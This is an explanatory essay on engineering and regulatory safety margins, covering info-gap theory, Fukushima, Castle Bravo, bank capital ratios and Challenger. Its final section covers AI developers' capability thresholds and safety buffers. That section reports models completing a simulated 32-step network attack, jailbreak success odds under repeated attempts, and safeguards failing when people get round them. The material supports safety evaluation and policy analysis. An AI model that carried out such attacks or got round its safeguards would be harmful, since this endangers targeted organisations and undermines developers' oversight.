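Here *q* is the decision, such as the height of the wall, and ũ is the best estimate of the unknown quantity *u*. U(α, ũ) contains every value of *u* within a distance α of the estimate. R is the result of the decision, and *r* is the worst result that people will accept.

The method is more useful when the options differ in how uncertain they are. Suppose a village must choose between a familiar wheat, which it expects to yield 100 tonnes, and a new one, which it expects to yield 150. The villagers think that errors of 10 tonnes for the familiar wheat are comparable to errors of 50 tonnes for the new one. To find the robustness of each, they subtract the harvest they need from the expected harvest and divide by 10 or 50:

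| Harvest needed | Robustness of familiar wheat | Robustness of new wheat |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tonnes | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 95 tonnes | 0.5 | 1.1 |

If the village needs 80 tonnes, the familiar wheat is the more robust choice despite its lower expected yield. If it needs 95, the new wheat is more robust, because people would go hungry if the familiar wheat yielded even slightly less than expected. More generally, Ben-Haim argues that the right choice depends on what people need.

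He also argues that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed, so people can sometimes choose the option with the best chance without knowing any probabilities. This holds for the wheat if the errors for both types follow the same pattern once the villagers have divided them by 10 and 50. But if the villagers have misjudged how uncertain the new wheat is, the more robust choice may be less likely to succeed.

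The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, the method's most persistent critic, objects in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) that it searches outward from a single estimate, which is likely to be poor when uncertainty is severe. The town's wall has a robustness of 0.5 whether the largest possible flood is 7 metres or 20. Sniedovich proves more generally that possibilities far from the estimate have no effect on the answer.

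Sniedovich (2012) calls the method an "incautious approach to severe uncertainty". In Sniedovich's own example, an investor divides her money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. Under the method, she should put 60% into the first asset if she expects returns of 16 and 14, and 50% if she expects 20 from each. Other estimates would lead her to put in everything or nothing. She can't rely on the resulting decision if she has no good reason to trust one estimate over another.

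Sniedovich also shows that info-gap theory is a special case of a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s, which is to choose the option with the best worst outcome. People can apply Wald's rule to every possibility instead of only those near an estimate, but it may then be far too cautious. For example, someone who follows the rule would choose an envelope that contains either $201 or $202 over one that contains one of six amounts between $2 and $500 million. And if there is no limit to how bad things can get, every option may have the same terrible worst case.

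Ben-Haim replies that Wald's rule requires a meaningful worst case, which people often cannot identify. Info-gap theory starts from an estimate because people have nothing else to start from. The analysis shows how large an error a decision can tolerate, and if the decision can tolerate enormous errors, people can be confident in it even if the truth is far from the estimate.

The reply is persuasive about what robustness measures, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is how to tell whether a given robustness is large. Ben-Haim accepts that the analyst must judge this. A town with a robustness of 0.5 still needs some idea of whether flood forecasts are usually wrong by 5% or by 500%, and the theory does not provide one.

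### Learning from past errors

A town can use the errors of earlier forecasts to help decide how high to build a flood wall. Suppose engineers have made 19 similar flood forecasts, and the actual floods were between 0.8 and 1.4 times the predicted height. The town could multiply its own forecast of 4 metres by 1.4 and build a wall of 5.6 metres.

If the new forecast is of the same kind as the other 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest error. The chance that the new flood exceeds the forecast by more than any earlier one did is therefore one in 20. In general, with *n* past forecasts it is

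1 ÷ (n + 1)

This result is useful because it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. But to get the chance down to one in a million, the town would need 999,999 similar forecasts. Past errors are therefore a good basis for a margin that may fail once in 20 or once in 100 uses, but not for one that must almost never fail.

The record also does not show how bad the exceptions will be. If the errors follow a power law with an exponent of 2, those that exceed the margin will average twice the margin, and with an exponent of 1.5 they will average three times the margin. Taleb added up the movements beyond 7% in each year for each variable in his market data, and found that one year's total did not predict the next year's.

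The past forecasts must also be similar to the new one. The National Academies raise this problem for nuclear weapons, where scientists can compare their computer models with old tests but have no clear way to tell whether the next error will be of similar size. The scientists had also adjusted some of the models to fit test results, so the errors measured on those tests may be smaller than the errors in new forecasts. It is safer to use forecasts that people recorded before they knew the outcome.

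The fivefold margin that Benjamin and colleagues propose for spacecraft uses past errors in this way, but it relies mainly on the history of the Space Shuttle. One vehicle's history is better than none, but it is a small basis for a general rule.

Many traditional safety factors probably developed through a less formal version of the same process. Engineers raised a factor after failures and lowered it when experience suggested that it was wasteful. Clausen and Cantwell compare this to a blindfolded walker who looks for the highest point in a landscape by feeling the slope at each step, and who forgets the earlier steps. The walker may end up somewhere good but cannot explain the route. A factor may reflect only habit, but it may also reflect many forgotten accidents, which is a reason to be careful about replacing it on the basis of a small new study.

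### Does every margin hide a probability?

Choosing a margin seems to commit people to a view about probability, even if they never state one. Suppose the town could raise its wall from 6 to 8 metres for $5 million, and the extra height would prevent $1 billion of damage if a flood came over the lower wall. If the town wants the lowest average cost and doesn't raise the wall, it is acting as if the chance of such a flood over the wall's lifetime is below 0.5%.

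This objection is partly right, because the size of a margin or an exposure limit reflects some judgement of what is likely. But the decision implies only that the chance is below 0.5%, so it could be one in 1,000 or one in a million.

The margin by itself also does not determine the probability of failure. With a ratio of 3.3, the detonator's chance of failure could be zero, four in a million or almost one in 20, depending on assumptions about the errors.

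However, exposure limits are hard to interpret and compare without a stated probability. Chiu (2020) points out that toxicologists assume their permitted doses are cautious but do not know how cautious, or what share of people the doses protect. Some assessments are much more cautious than others. A regulator comparing two chemicals may therefore be unable to tell whether one has a lower limit because it is more dangerous or because scientists know less about it. This makes it hard to decide which chemical to clean up first.

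Clausen and Cantwell accept that safety factors contain information about probabilities. The rule that motorists stay three seconds behind the car ahead reflects typical reaction times, typical brakes and the value of arriving quickly. Two seconds would leave too little time for slow reactions, four would add safety that most drivers do not need, and a rule of 2.9999 seconds would be impossible to follow. With good enough data, someone could perhaps derive the three seconds from probabilities and values.

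But they treat such rules as methods for reaching decisions, not as standards of what is right. So in their view the hidden probability doesn't count against a rule, which can be good even if nobody has done that calculation.

This answer justifies having a rule more than it justifies any particular number. Clausen and Cantwell say many safety factors are educated guesses, made because somebody had to give an answer. People who use them take an "epistemic risk", meaning they may be wrong about how much danger they face, so they should treat any verdict of "sufficiently safe" as provisional.

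People who can give only a rough range of probabilities can use a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, which Clausen and Cantwell describe. They first keep every option that is best under at least one probability in the range. If more than one option remains, they choose the one with the best result under its least favourable probability.

Suppose the town thinks the chance of a flood above 6 metres is somewhere between 0.1% and 1%. Without the higher wall, the expected damage is between $1 million and $10 million. Raising the wall costs $5 million, which is worthwhile at 1% but not at 0.1%, so both options pass the first step. In the second step, the town compares the $5 million cost with the highest expected damage, $10 million, and raises the wall. If the range were 0.01% to 0.1%, the expected damage would be at most $1 million and the town would leave the wall as it is. The town still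 has to state a range, but it does not need to know the exact probability.

### When is a margin good enough?

A safety margin can always be larger, so anyone who sets one must stop somewhere. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A driver who stays three seconds behind the next car is satisficing on safety, because four seconds would be safer.

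Clausen and Cantwell doubt that a decision can be right because it is "good enough", since it seems irrational to knowingly pass up a better option. They cite the philosopher Henry Richardson's argument that satisficing is either incoherent or trivial. If "better" means better all things considered, nobody has a reason to choose the worse option. If it means better in one respect, such as safety, then accepting less safety to save money is an ordinary trade-off.

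Ben-Haim's defence is that people under severe uncertainty know only which option is best according to their model, which may be badly wrong. A village that plants the familiar wheat gives up a harvest that is only predicted to be larger, in exchange for a better chance of having enough to eat.

A supporter of maximising could agree with the village's choice and still reject satisficing, because the familiar wheat may also have the highest expected value if hunger does much more harm than a surplus does good. Ben-Haim acknowledges that both approaches may involve maximising something. The two sides still disagree about whether people who do not trust the probabilities should try to calculate an expected value.

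Satisficing is easier to defend as a way to decide when to stop looking. Clausen and Cantwell describe a company that improves a medicine until it is safe enough and then works on making it cheaper. The company does not need to put a price on every small reduction in risk, but it must decide what counts as safe enough. If it sets that standard too low, the medicine will be dangerous however carefully the company applies the standard.

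## How have margins and limits fared when the models were wrong?

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 13 metres high hit two Japanese nuclear plants, Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi. Planners had assumed tsunamis of about 3 metres and left a large margin at both sites, but only Onagawa's was large enough. Its three reactors shut down safely, while three of the six at Fukushima Daiichi melted down.

The table gives heights above a reference sea level for these plants and for Fukushima Daini, 12 km south of Fukushima Daiichi. Most of the figures come from the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). The original estimate for Onagawa comes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2014).

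| Plant | Original tsunami estimate | Main site | Tsunami in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | about 3 m | 14.8 m | 13 m |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 3.1 m | 10 m (Units 1–4), 13 m (Units 5–6) | 13 m |
| Fukushima Daini | 3.1–3.7 m | 12 m | 9 m |

The original safety factor at Units 1–4 of Fukushima Daiichi was about 3.2, but the tsunami was 4.2 times as high as estimated. Onagawa's safety factor was almost 5.

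Onagawa's owner, Tohoku Electric, found that past tsunamis in the region had averaged about 3 metres, and built the plant at almost five times that height. TEPCO, which owned both Fukushima plants, had a natural bluff 35 metres high at Fukushima Daiichi, far above any wave that reached the plant in 2011. In 1967 it removed 25 metres of the bluff to cut construction costs and make equipment easier to transport.

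Both companies later learned that 3 metres was too low. By 2006 a newer method gave a height of 13.6 metres at Onagawa, which left a margin of 1.2 metres. The ground near the plant then sank more than a metre in the 2011 earthquake, so the main site probably escaped flooding by less than a metre.

At Fukushima Daiichi the newer method gave a tsunami height of only 5.7 metres. But in 2008 TEPCO calculated the effect of a magnitude 8.2 earthquake anywhere along the undersea trench off the coast, and found that water could reach 15.7 metres on part of the site. In 2011 the tsunami reached 15.5 metres. TEPCO had not acted on the calculation because there was no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima, and it had asked for more studies.

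The National Research Council thinks that modest changes such as moving the backup generators higher and sealing entrances might have reduced the damage at Fukushima. Synolakis and Kânoğlu, in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, say that experts had grossly underestimated the earthquake that the plant had to withstand. The official 2005 hazard map gave a maximum magnitude of 7.7 to 8.0 for this coast, but the 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and released about 30 times as much energy as one of 8.0. By 2008 TEPCO had a much better forecast but was still debating whether to believe it. The Onagawa plant's height protected it without anyone having to accept a new forecast in time.

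Onagawa also had a margin against shaking. It was the closest plant to the epicentre, and the shaking exceeded what its engineers had designed for. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency credited its safety margins with preventing serious damage, according to the Star-Advertiser's *IAEA* report.

What happened to each reactor depended on which power equipment survived as well as on the height of the site. At Fukushima Daiichi, the flood disabled pumps, electrical panels, batteries and nearly all the backup generators, so one event defeated many barriers. One air-cooled generator survived at Unit 6 and kept Units 5 and 6 safe. At Fukushima Daini, water 2–3 metres deep flooded part of the site even though it stood higher than the estimated wave. Workers saved the reactors there with the help of one surviving outside power line and nearly 9 km of temporary cable.

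Some of TEPCO's other precautions helped against a danger they were not meant for. After an earthquake in 2007, the company gave Fukushima Daiichi an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a fire suppression system that could also pump water into the reactors, and workers used both during the 2011 accident.

### Castle Bravo

The United States exploded the hydrogen bomb Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers had overlooked the contribution of lithium-7 to the explosion. The yield was 15 megatons instead of the expected 5 to 6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. Fallout forced the evacuation of three atolls and exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation.

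Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) argue in *Castle Bravo*, an official history, that the unexpected yield was mostly not to blame for the fallout, although people often cite it as the cause. The weapon designers had told the organisers in February that 15 megatons was possible, though unlikely. The organisers' policy was to protect equipment against the most probable yield and people against the largest possible one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, kept aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet think this margin may have prevented deaths from the blast.

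The planners also added three margins to their fallout forecast:

| Assumption | Previous figure | Figure for Castle Bravo |
|---|---|---|
| Time during which dangerous fallout would land | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Smallest particles that mattered | 0.10 mm | 0.07 mm |
| Extra spread on each side of the fallout zone | 10° | 15° |

The change in particle size alone doubled the area that the forecast treated as dangerous. But all three margins relied on a mistaken model of where the fallout would come from. The planners assumed that it would fall from a column 15 miles wide, and that debris carried higher, into the stratosphere, would stay there until it was no longer dangerous. They had some evidence for this, because scientists had accounted for only about 5% of the debris from a 10.4-megaton test in 1952.

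In fact, large particles fell quickly from a cloud about 100 miles wide. Potentially lethal fallout began to reach uninhabited islands 110 miles away within five hours. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that if the planners had extended the edges of their danger zone by 40 miles to allow for the wider cloud, the zone would have included two of the atolls that they later had to evacuate. The planners had allowed generously for several uncertain numbers but too little for the size of the cloud.

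The task force's weather officer proposed giving less weight to the requirement that high winds blow the cloud away from inhabited islands, because the theory predicted that most of the debris would stay in the stratosphere. His superiors kept the rule because nobody had proved the theory. The wind forecast for the test was close to correct, but the cloud was so wide that fallout reached the islands anyway.

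Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the inhabited atolls would have been contaminated even if Castle Bravo had produced only its expected yield. Their main evidence is a later 7-megaton test, whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes, three times the width that planners had assumed for Castle Bravo. But Castle Bravo's cloud was 75 miles wide after ten minutes, with almost three times the area of the later test's cloud, so the higher yield probably made the contamination much worse. One author worked at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, and the other at a US defence agency, so both institutions had an interest in the question.

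The official Danger Area around the test site measured about 335 by 150 miles. Its main purpose was to keep foreign ships and aircraft from spying on the tests, although many accounts treat it as a safety zone that proved too small. The government even moved the area's planned eastern boundary so that the people of Rongelap could keep fishing and gathering food at a neighbouring atoll. After Castle Bravo, officials enlarged the zone to 570,000 square miles, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, more than eleven times its previous area.

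Evacuating the nearest atolls before the test would have been a true exposure limit. It would have protected the islanders from the immediate fallout regardless of the yield, the wind or the shape of the cloud, although they could still have returned to contaminated homes.

### Banks in the financial crisis

A bank's capital is its safety margin against losses. Regulators measure it in two main ways:

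- leverage ratio = capital ÷ total assets
- risk-based ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

The risk-based ratio gives less weight to assets that regulators or banks consider safe. A bank with $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 4%. If the rules count those assets as only $50 billion because many of them seem safe, its risk-based ratio is 8%, but a 4% fall in the value of its assets would still wipe out its capital. A minimum leverage ratio also works as an exposure limit, because it caps how much a bank can own for each dollar of capital.

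*Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), a Bank of England paper, tested which ratio had given better warning of the 2007–2009 crisis. It covered 116 banks in 25 countries, nearly all the world's banks with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 of the 116 had failed. For each ratio, the researchers looked for the cut-off that best separated the failures from the survivors.

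| | Median of failed banks | Median of survivors | Best cut-off | Failures caught minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 3.46% | 4.69% | 4.15% | 40 percentage points |
| Risk-based ratio | 7.89% | 8.34% | 8.72% | 22 percentage points |

The last column is the percentage of failed banks below the cut-off minus the percentage of surviving banks below it, so a perfect indicator would score 100. The best cut-off for the risk-based ratio was above the survivors' median, so it gave false alarms for more than half of them.

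This result does not show that a simple ratio beats banks' own risk models. The risk-based ratios in the study came from the older Basel I rules, which sorted assets into only a few broad categories. The study could not test the more complex ratios that some banks later calculated with their own models. There are other reasons for caution:

- Governments rescued many banks before they could default, so the researchers had to use some judgement about which ones had failed.
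- They chose the cut-offs using the same banks on which they tested them, which makes both ratios look more accurate than they would be in a new crisis.
- A low leverage ratio may have been a sign of a reckless bank, in which case forcing the bank to hold more capital might not have saved it.

The leverage ratio also predicted failure less well among the American banks in the study, which, unlike most of the others, already had to meet a leverage limit. Preliminary work for the study, presented in 2012, included a separate analysis of about 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed. In that group, the risk-based ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably.

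One possible reason is that a leverage limit encourages banks to buy riskier assets, since it requires the same capital for a government bond as for a speculative loan. Another is that the risks of small banks are simpler and easier to put into a formula. Before the crisis, American banks could also move loans off their balance sheets, where the leverage ratio did not count them.

The small banks also gave some support for simplicity. The researchers fitted a model with five indicators to random samples of 100 banks and used it to predict failures among other banks. Every model with a single indicator did better. With samples of 1,000 banks, the five-indicator model improved but still did worse than one that used only a bank's liquidity (its cash and easily sold assets). In the journal version of the Bank of England paper, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) conclude that simple methods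 can sometimes beat complex ones.

### Leverage limits since the crisis

International rules now include a minimum leverage ratio of 3%. The banks that failed had a median ratio of 3.46%, so a 3% minimum would not have excluded most of them. The modern ratio is harder to meet because it counts many off-balance-sheet commitments and defines capital more narrowly, but the comparison still shows that a simple limit can be too loose.

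The United States has stricter requirements for its largest banks but relaxed them in a rule that was completed in November 2025 and took effect on 1 April 2026. Banking Dive reports that the minimum for the largest banking groups fell from 5% to 3% plus half of a surcharge that varies between groups. For their bank subsidiaries, it fell from 6% to 4%. The rule cut the subsidiaries' required capital by an average of 28%, but that of whole groups by less than 2%, so the Federal Reserve expected almost all of the capital to stay within the groups.

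The OCC (2025), a US bank regulator, argued that the leverage ratio should be a backstop to the risk-based rules. If the leverage ratio is the stricter of the two, a bank has less reason to do safe business that earns little. This is a drawback of ignoring risk, but a lower backstop gives less protection if the risk weights are wrong.

Small American banks can choose a leverage rule instead of the risk-based rules. Regulators lowered the minimum ratio for this option, effective 1 July 2026 (Newsroom America). *CBLR overhaul opens door to 348 more banks* (Walker, 2026) found that the change left only 60 of these banks ineligible. In the 2012 results, the risk-based ratio gave the better warning for small American banks, though a higher minimum can make up for a cruder measure.

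### The Challenger and its "safety factor of three"

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber O-rings should have formed a seal.

NASA already knew that hot gas sometimes damaged the rings. On a flight a year earlier, the gas had eroded one ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In tests, a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials concluded that the seal had a safety factor of three.

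The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected this in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). He compared the seal to a new bridge on which a beam cracks one-third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge has not collapsed, but in Feynman's words "there was no safety factor at all", because the beam should not have cracked. The engineers had not designed the O-rings to erode, so any erosion meant they did not understand what was happening.

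The officials had also compared the ring's capacity with the damage they had already seen rather than the worst they should have expected, and they had no good reason to think the damage on the next flight would be no worse. NASA had a formula for predicting erosion, but Feynman pointed out that some of the measurements behind it were twice as high as the formula predicted. An error of that size would by itself reduce a factor of three to 1.5.

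The factor also applied to only one way the seal could fail. Gas could blow past a ring without eroding it first, and this was more likely in cold weather, when the rubber was too stiff to fill the gap quickly. The temperature at Challenger's launch was 36°F (2°C), 15°F colder than at any earlier launch. Each joint had a second O-ring as a backup, but it was made of the same rubber and was just as cold. NASA had decided in 1982 that it could not rely on the second ring to work if the first failed.

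### How people use up a margin

Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Each safe return after damage to the O-rings made the damage seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the "normalization of deviance". She argued that the managers were mostly following NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. They accepted only slightly more damage with each decision, so no single decision was obviously reckless.

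As with the Large Hadron Collider, a safe record was weak evidence of safety. If each flight had a one in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights would still be about 38%. Nobody has a good estimate of how often organisations come to tolerate deviations like this, because researchers usually look for the pattern only after an accident.

People can also use up a margin by taking more risks because they feel safer, which researchers call risk compensation. Suppose better brakes reduce a car's braking distance from 50 metres to 40 at the same speed. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a driver who goes 5% faster needs about 44 metres and keeps more than half of the benefit, but one who goes 12% faster needs about 50 metres and loses the benefit.

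Studies of real drivers have found very different effects from anti-lock brakes. In a trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s, cars with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as cars without them. In 2009 the US road safety agency estimated that anti-lock brakes reduced crashes by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks and vans, but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. These results do not prove that drivers became more reckless, because anti-lock brakes also change how a car responds when a driver brakes and swerves in an emergency.

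The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules had saved people inside cars but caused more pedestrian deaths. If he was right, risk compensation (people driving less carefully because they feel safer) had cancelled most or all of the benefit. But when Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat belt laws in 2003, they found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that wearing them made people drive less carefully.

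Risk compensation is probably strongest when people notice the protection and gain something by using it up. Drivers can tell when their brakes are better, for example, and can get home sooner by relying on them. Compensation is probably weaker for seat belts, which don't make it any easier to drive fast, and for office floors, because few people who work in an office know how much spare strength its floor has.

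Smith (2020) concludes in *The leverage ratio* that the rule does not seem to have caused the excessive risk-taking its critics predicted. Banks have a clear motive for risk compensation, because they can earn more by taking more risk, and they know exactly what the rules require. Research that Smith draws on found that banks under a leverage limit did take somewhat more risk, which offset part of the limit's benefit, but their extra capital still made them safer overall.

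A margin can also shrink because the danger turns out to be greater than people thought. The margin at Onagawa fell from almost 12 metres at construction to 1.2 metres in 2006 because estimates of the tsunami rose, while the height of the site stayed the same. Tohoku Electric kept checking that height against new estimates. An owner who relied on the original estimate, which put the plant at five times the height of the expected wave, would have thought the plant was safer than it was.

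### What case histories can show

Disasters leave a much better record than margins that work. Suppose 20 buildings face loads that their designers did not foresee, and extra strength saves 18 of them. Investigators write long reports about the two that collapse, while the owners of the other 18 may never know how close their buildings came to collapsing. Someone who read only the reports would think that safety margins fail every time, although they worked in 90% of the cases where they were needed.

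The imaginary record also leaves out the other 980 buildings, whose owners paid for strength they have not needed. They may need it later, but a history of only narrow escapes would make the margins look like better value than they were.

The 2011 tsunami shows the same bias. Onagawa is well known largely because a similar plant melted down. Far fewer people have heard of Tokai Daini, another Japanese plant, where a 5.4-metre wave flooded some pumps but not the main site, which stood at 8 metres. Hindsight also affects how people judge the planners. If the wave had been 16 metres high, Onagawa would have flooded too, and its planners might now be considered careless for the same decision.

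Studying only some cases can hide the cause of a disaster as well as the value of a margin. On the evening before the Challenger launch, managers and engineers discussed whether cold weather could damage the O-rings. They compared the temperatures of only those flights that had O-ring damage, and saw no clear pattern. The presidential commission later looked at all the flights and found damage after only 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above, but after every launch below that temperature.

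The bank study avoids part of this problem because it included survivors as well as failures. But all its banks went through the same crisis, in which one bank's troubles often spread to others, so the 42 failures provide much less evidence than 42 independent accidents would. The next crisis may come from a different kind of loss, and another measure might give better warning of it.

A single case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. At Onagawa, a large margin protected the plant from a wave more than four times as high as its planners had first assumed. In the Castle Bravo test, several deliberate margins failed together because they all depended on the same mistaken theory.

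To learn how margins fare when models are wrong, organisations would have to record every time a load exceeded the forecast and the margin held, and treat those events as warnings. NASA kept detailed records of damaged O-rings, but its officials used them to argue that the next flight would be safe.

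## What safety margins do AI rules and developers use, and are they wide enough?

AI developers try to leave a margin by strengthening their safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. They choose a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards, and test how close new models are to it. The load is the model's measured ability, and the capacity is the threshold. The safeguards have a second margin, where the load is whatever attackers try or whatever the model does against its instructions, and the capacity is the most the safeguards can withstand.

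A bridge engineer can calculate a safety margin by expressing load and strength in tonnes and subtracting one from the other, but AI developers have no common unit for their thresholds and test results. They mostly describe thresholds in words, such as the ability to automate cyberattacks "against reasonably hardened targets", while their tests produce scores, and nobody knows exactly which score corresponds to each description.

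Even a clear score can be a poor measure of how far a model is from a dangerous level of capability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The UK government's AI Security Institute built it to test models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Whole attack completed |
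|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

In February 2026, the best model in the table completed an average of 16 steps, half of the attack, so someone counting steps might have inferred a safety factor of two. Two months later, the average had risen only to 22 steps, but a model completed the whole attack in most of its attempts.

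Long chains of steps can produce such jumps because a modest improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole attack. Suppose every step has the same chance of success and a single failure ends the attack. A model with a 90% chance at each step completes all 32 steps about 3% of the time. At 95% it completes them about 19% of the time, and at 98% about 52% of the time.

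The strength of safeguards is just as hard to measure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses software that screens conversations and looks for suspicious accounts, so its overall protection is presumably stronger. But a refusal rate does not measure how skilled or persistent an attacker must be to get past the safeguards.

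### The European safety margin

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a safety margin for the most advanced models but does not specify its size or unit. Signing is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

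Under Measure 4.1 of the code, companies define tiers of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. Companies then decide whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin" that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must allow for limits, changes and uncertainties in:

- the sources of risk, for example if a model gains abilities after the assessment
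- the assessment, for example if tests fail to bring out a model's abilities or similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past
- the safeguards, for example if people get around them or switch them off

These correspond fairly well to the heavier loads, mistaken theories and weak materials that structural engineers allow for. But building codes specify the required safety factor, whereas Measure 4.1 gives no number.

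The measure still has some force, because a company may develop, sell or use a model only if the risks are acceptable after it has applied the margin. Measure 7.2 also requires the company to describe to the EU's AI Office the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The office could use these reports to compare companies and see whether their margins shrink over time.

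The reference to the past accuracy of assessments could be especially useful, because a company could base its margin on the errors in its own past assessments. This method would have the same limits as when a town uses it for a flood wall.

### Anthropic's safety buffer

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) aimed for a "safety buffer" of a factor of six in effective compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Effective compute also accounts for better training methods, by estimating how much calculation the same result would have taken without them.

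The company designed its tests to raise an alarm before a model reached the level of real concern. It promised to run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from other sources. It made the buffer between the alarm and the level of concern larger than the interval between tests, so that training could safely continue during the tests.

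Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests are set to trigger an alarm at 100. A model at 99 units just passes, and its next test comes at 396, four times as much. That test triggers the alarm before the model reaches 600, but the remaining safety margin is only a factor of about 1.5. If the tests have missed abilities equivalent to more than a further 50% increase in effective compute, the model is already past the danger level.

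Anthropic described the factor of six as an aim, and nobody could easily check whether the tests achieved it. That would have required knowing how much effective compute separated a model that barely triggered the warning from one that was dangerous, and no such dangerous model existed. The company acknowledged that it could not establish a true upper limit on a model's abilities. It also thought that later, more dangerous levels might need a larger buffer or tests after every doubling of effective compute.

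The buffer could also be too large. If a model set off the alarm and Anthropic concluded that the tests were too cautious, it would write new ones before continuing training. This is reasonable if the tests were too strict, but an organisation that revises its alarms after they go off can also use up its margin without noticing, as NASA did with the Space Shuttle's damaged seals.

Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. It replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement that Anthropic judge whether a model was far enough below each threshold.

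The 2026 versions rely on risk reports and written arguments. Anterola and colleagues report that version 3.2, from April 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but does not specify in advance which test results would show a model had crossed them. Instead, it calls for "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly increase the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. The safety buffer is therefore now part of the case the company makes for each model.

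Anthropic also stopped listing cyberattacks as a category that might get its own threshold. So when Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, it triggered no formal requirement under the policy. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it only twice, but OpenAI had a cyber threshold and applied extra safeguards.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it meets its legal duties, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't say how large they will be. Its main margin, which the framework gives as an example, has been to treat models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence.

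This kind of margin widens when the company knows less, which is an advantage over a fixed multiple. But its size depends on how much evidence OpenAI requires to rule something out, and the framework leaves that to a "holistic judgment".

OpenAI used this approach with Astra. Its *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High for cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of striking test results, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It tightened security and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new standard. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached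 Critical.

The precaution gave OpenAI 25 extra days of stronger protection while the model was still unreleased, which counts in favour of the rule. But Astra already existed when the first alarm came, so the margin did not stop OpenAI from training a model with Critical abilities before the stronger controls were in place. A test that raised the alarm earlier in training, as Anthropic intended in 2023, might have.

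Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is closer to Anthropic's original design. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches them. The gap between the two is meant to be wide enough that a model will not reach the critical level before its next full assessment. The company may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress is too fast for its "safety buffer". The framework gives no figure for the buffer and no fixed interval between assessments.

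In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower set of capability levels, called "tracked capability levels". These help the company find less extreme risks sooner, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). They could also give it some practice with safeguards before it faces the worst dangers.

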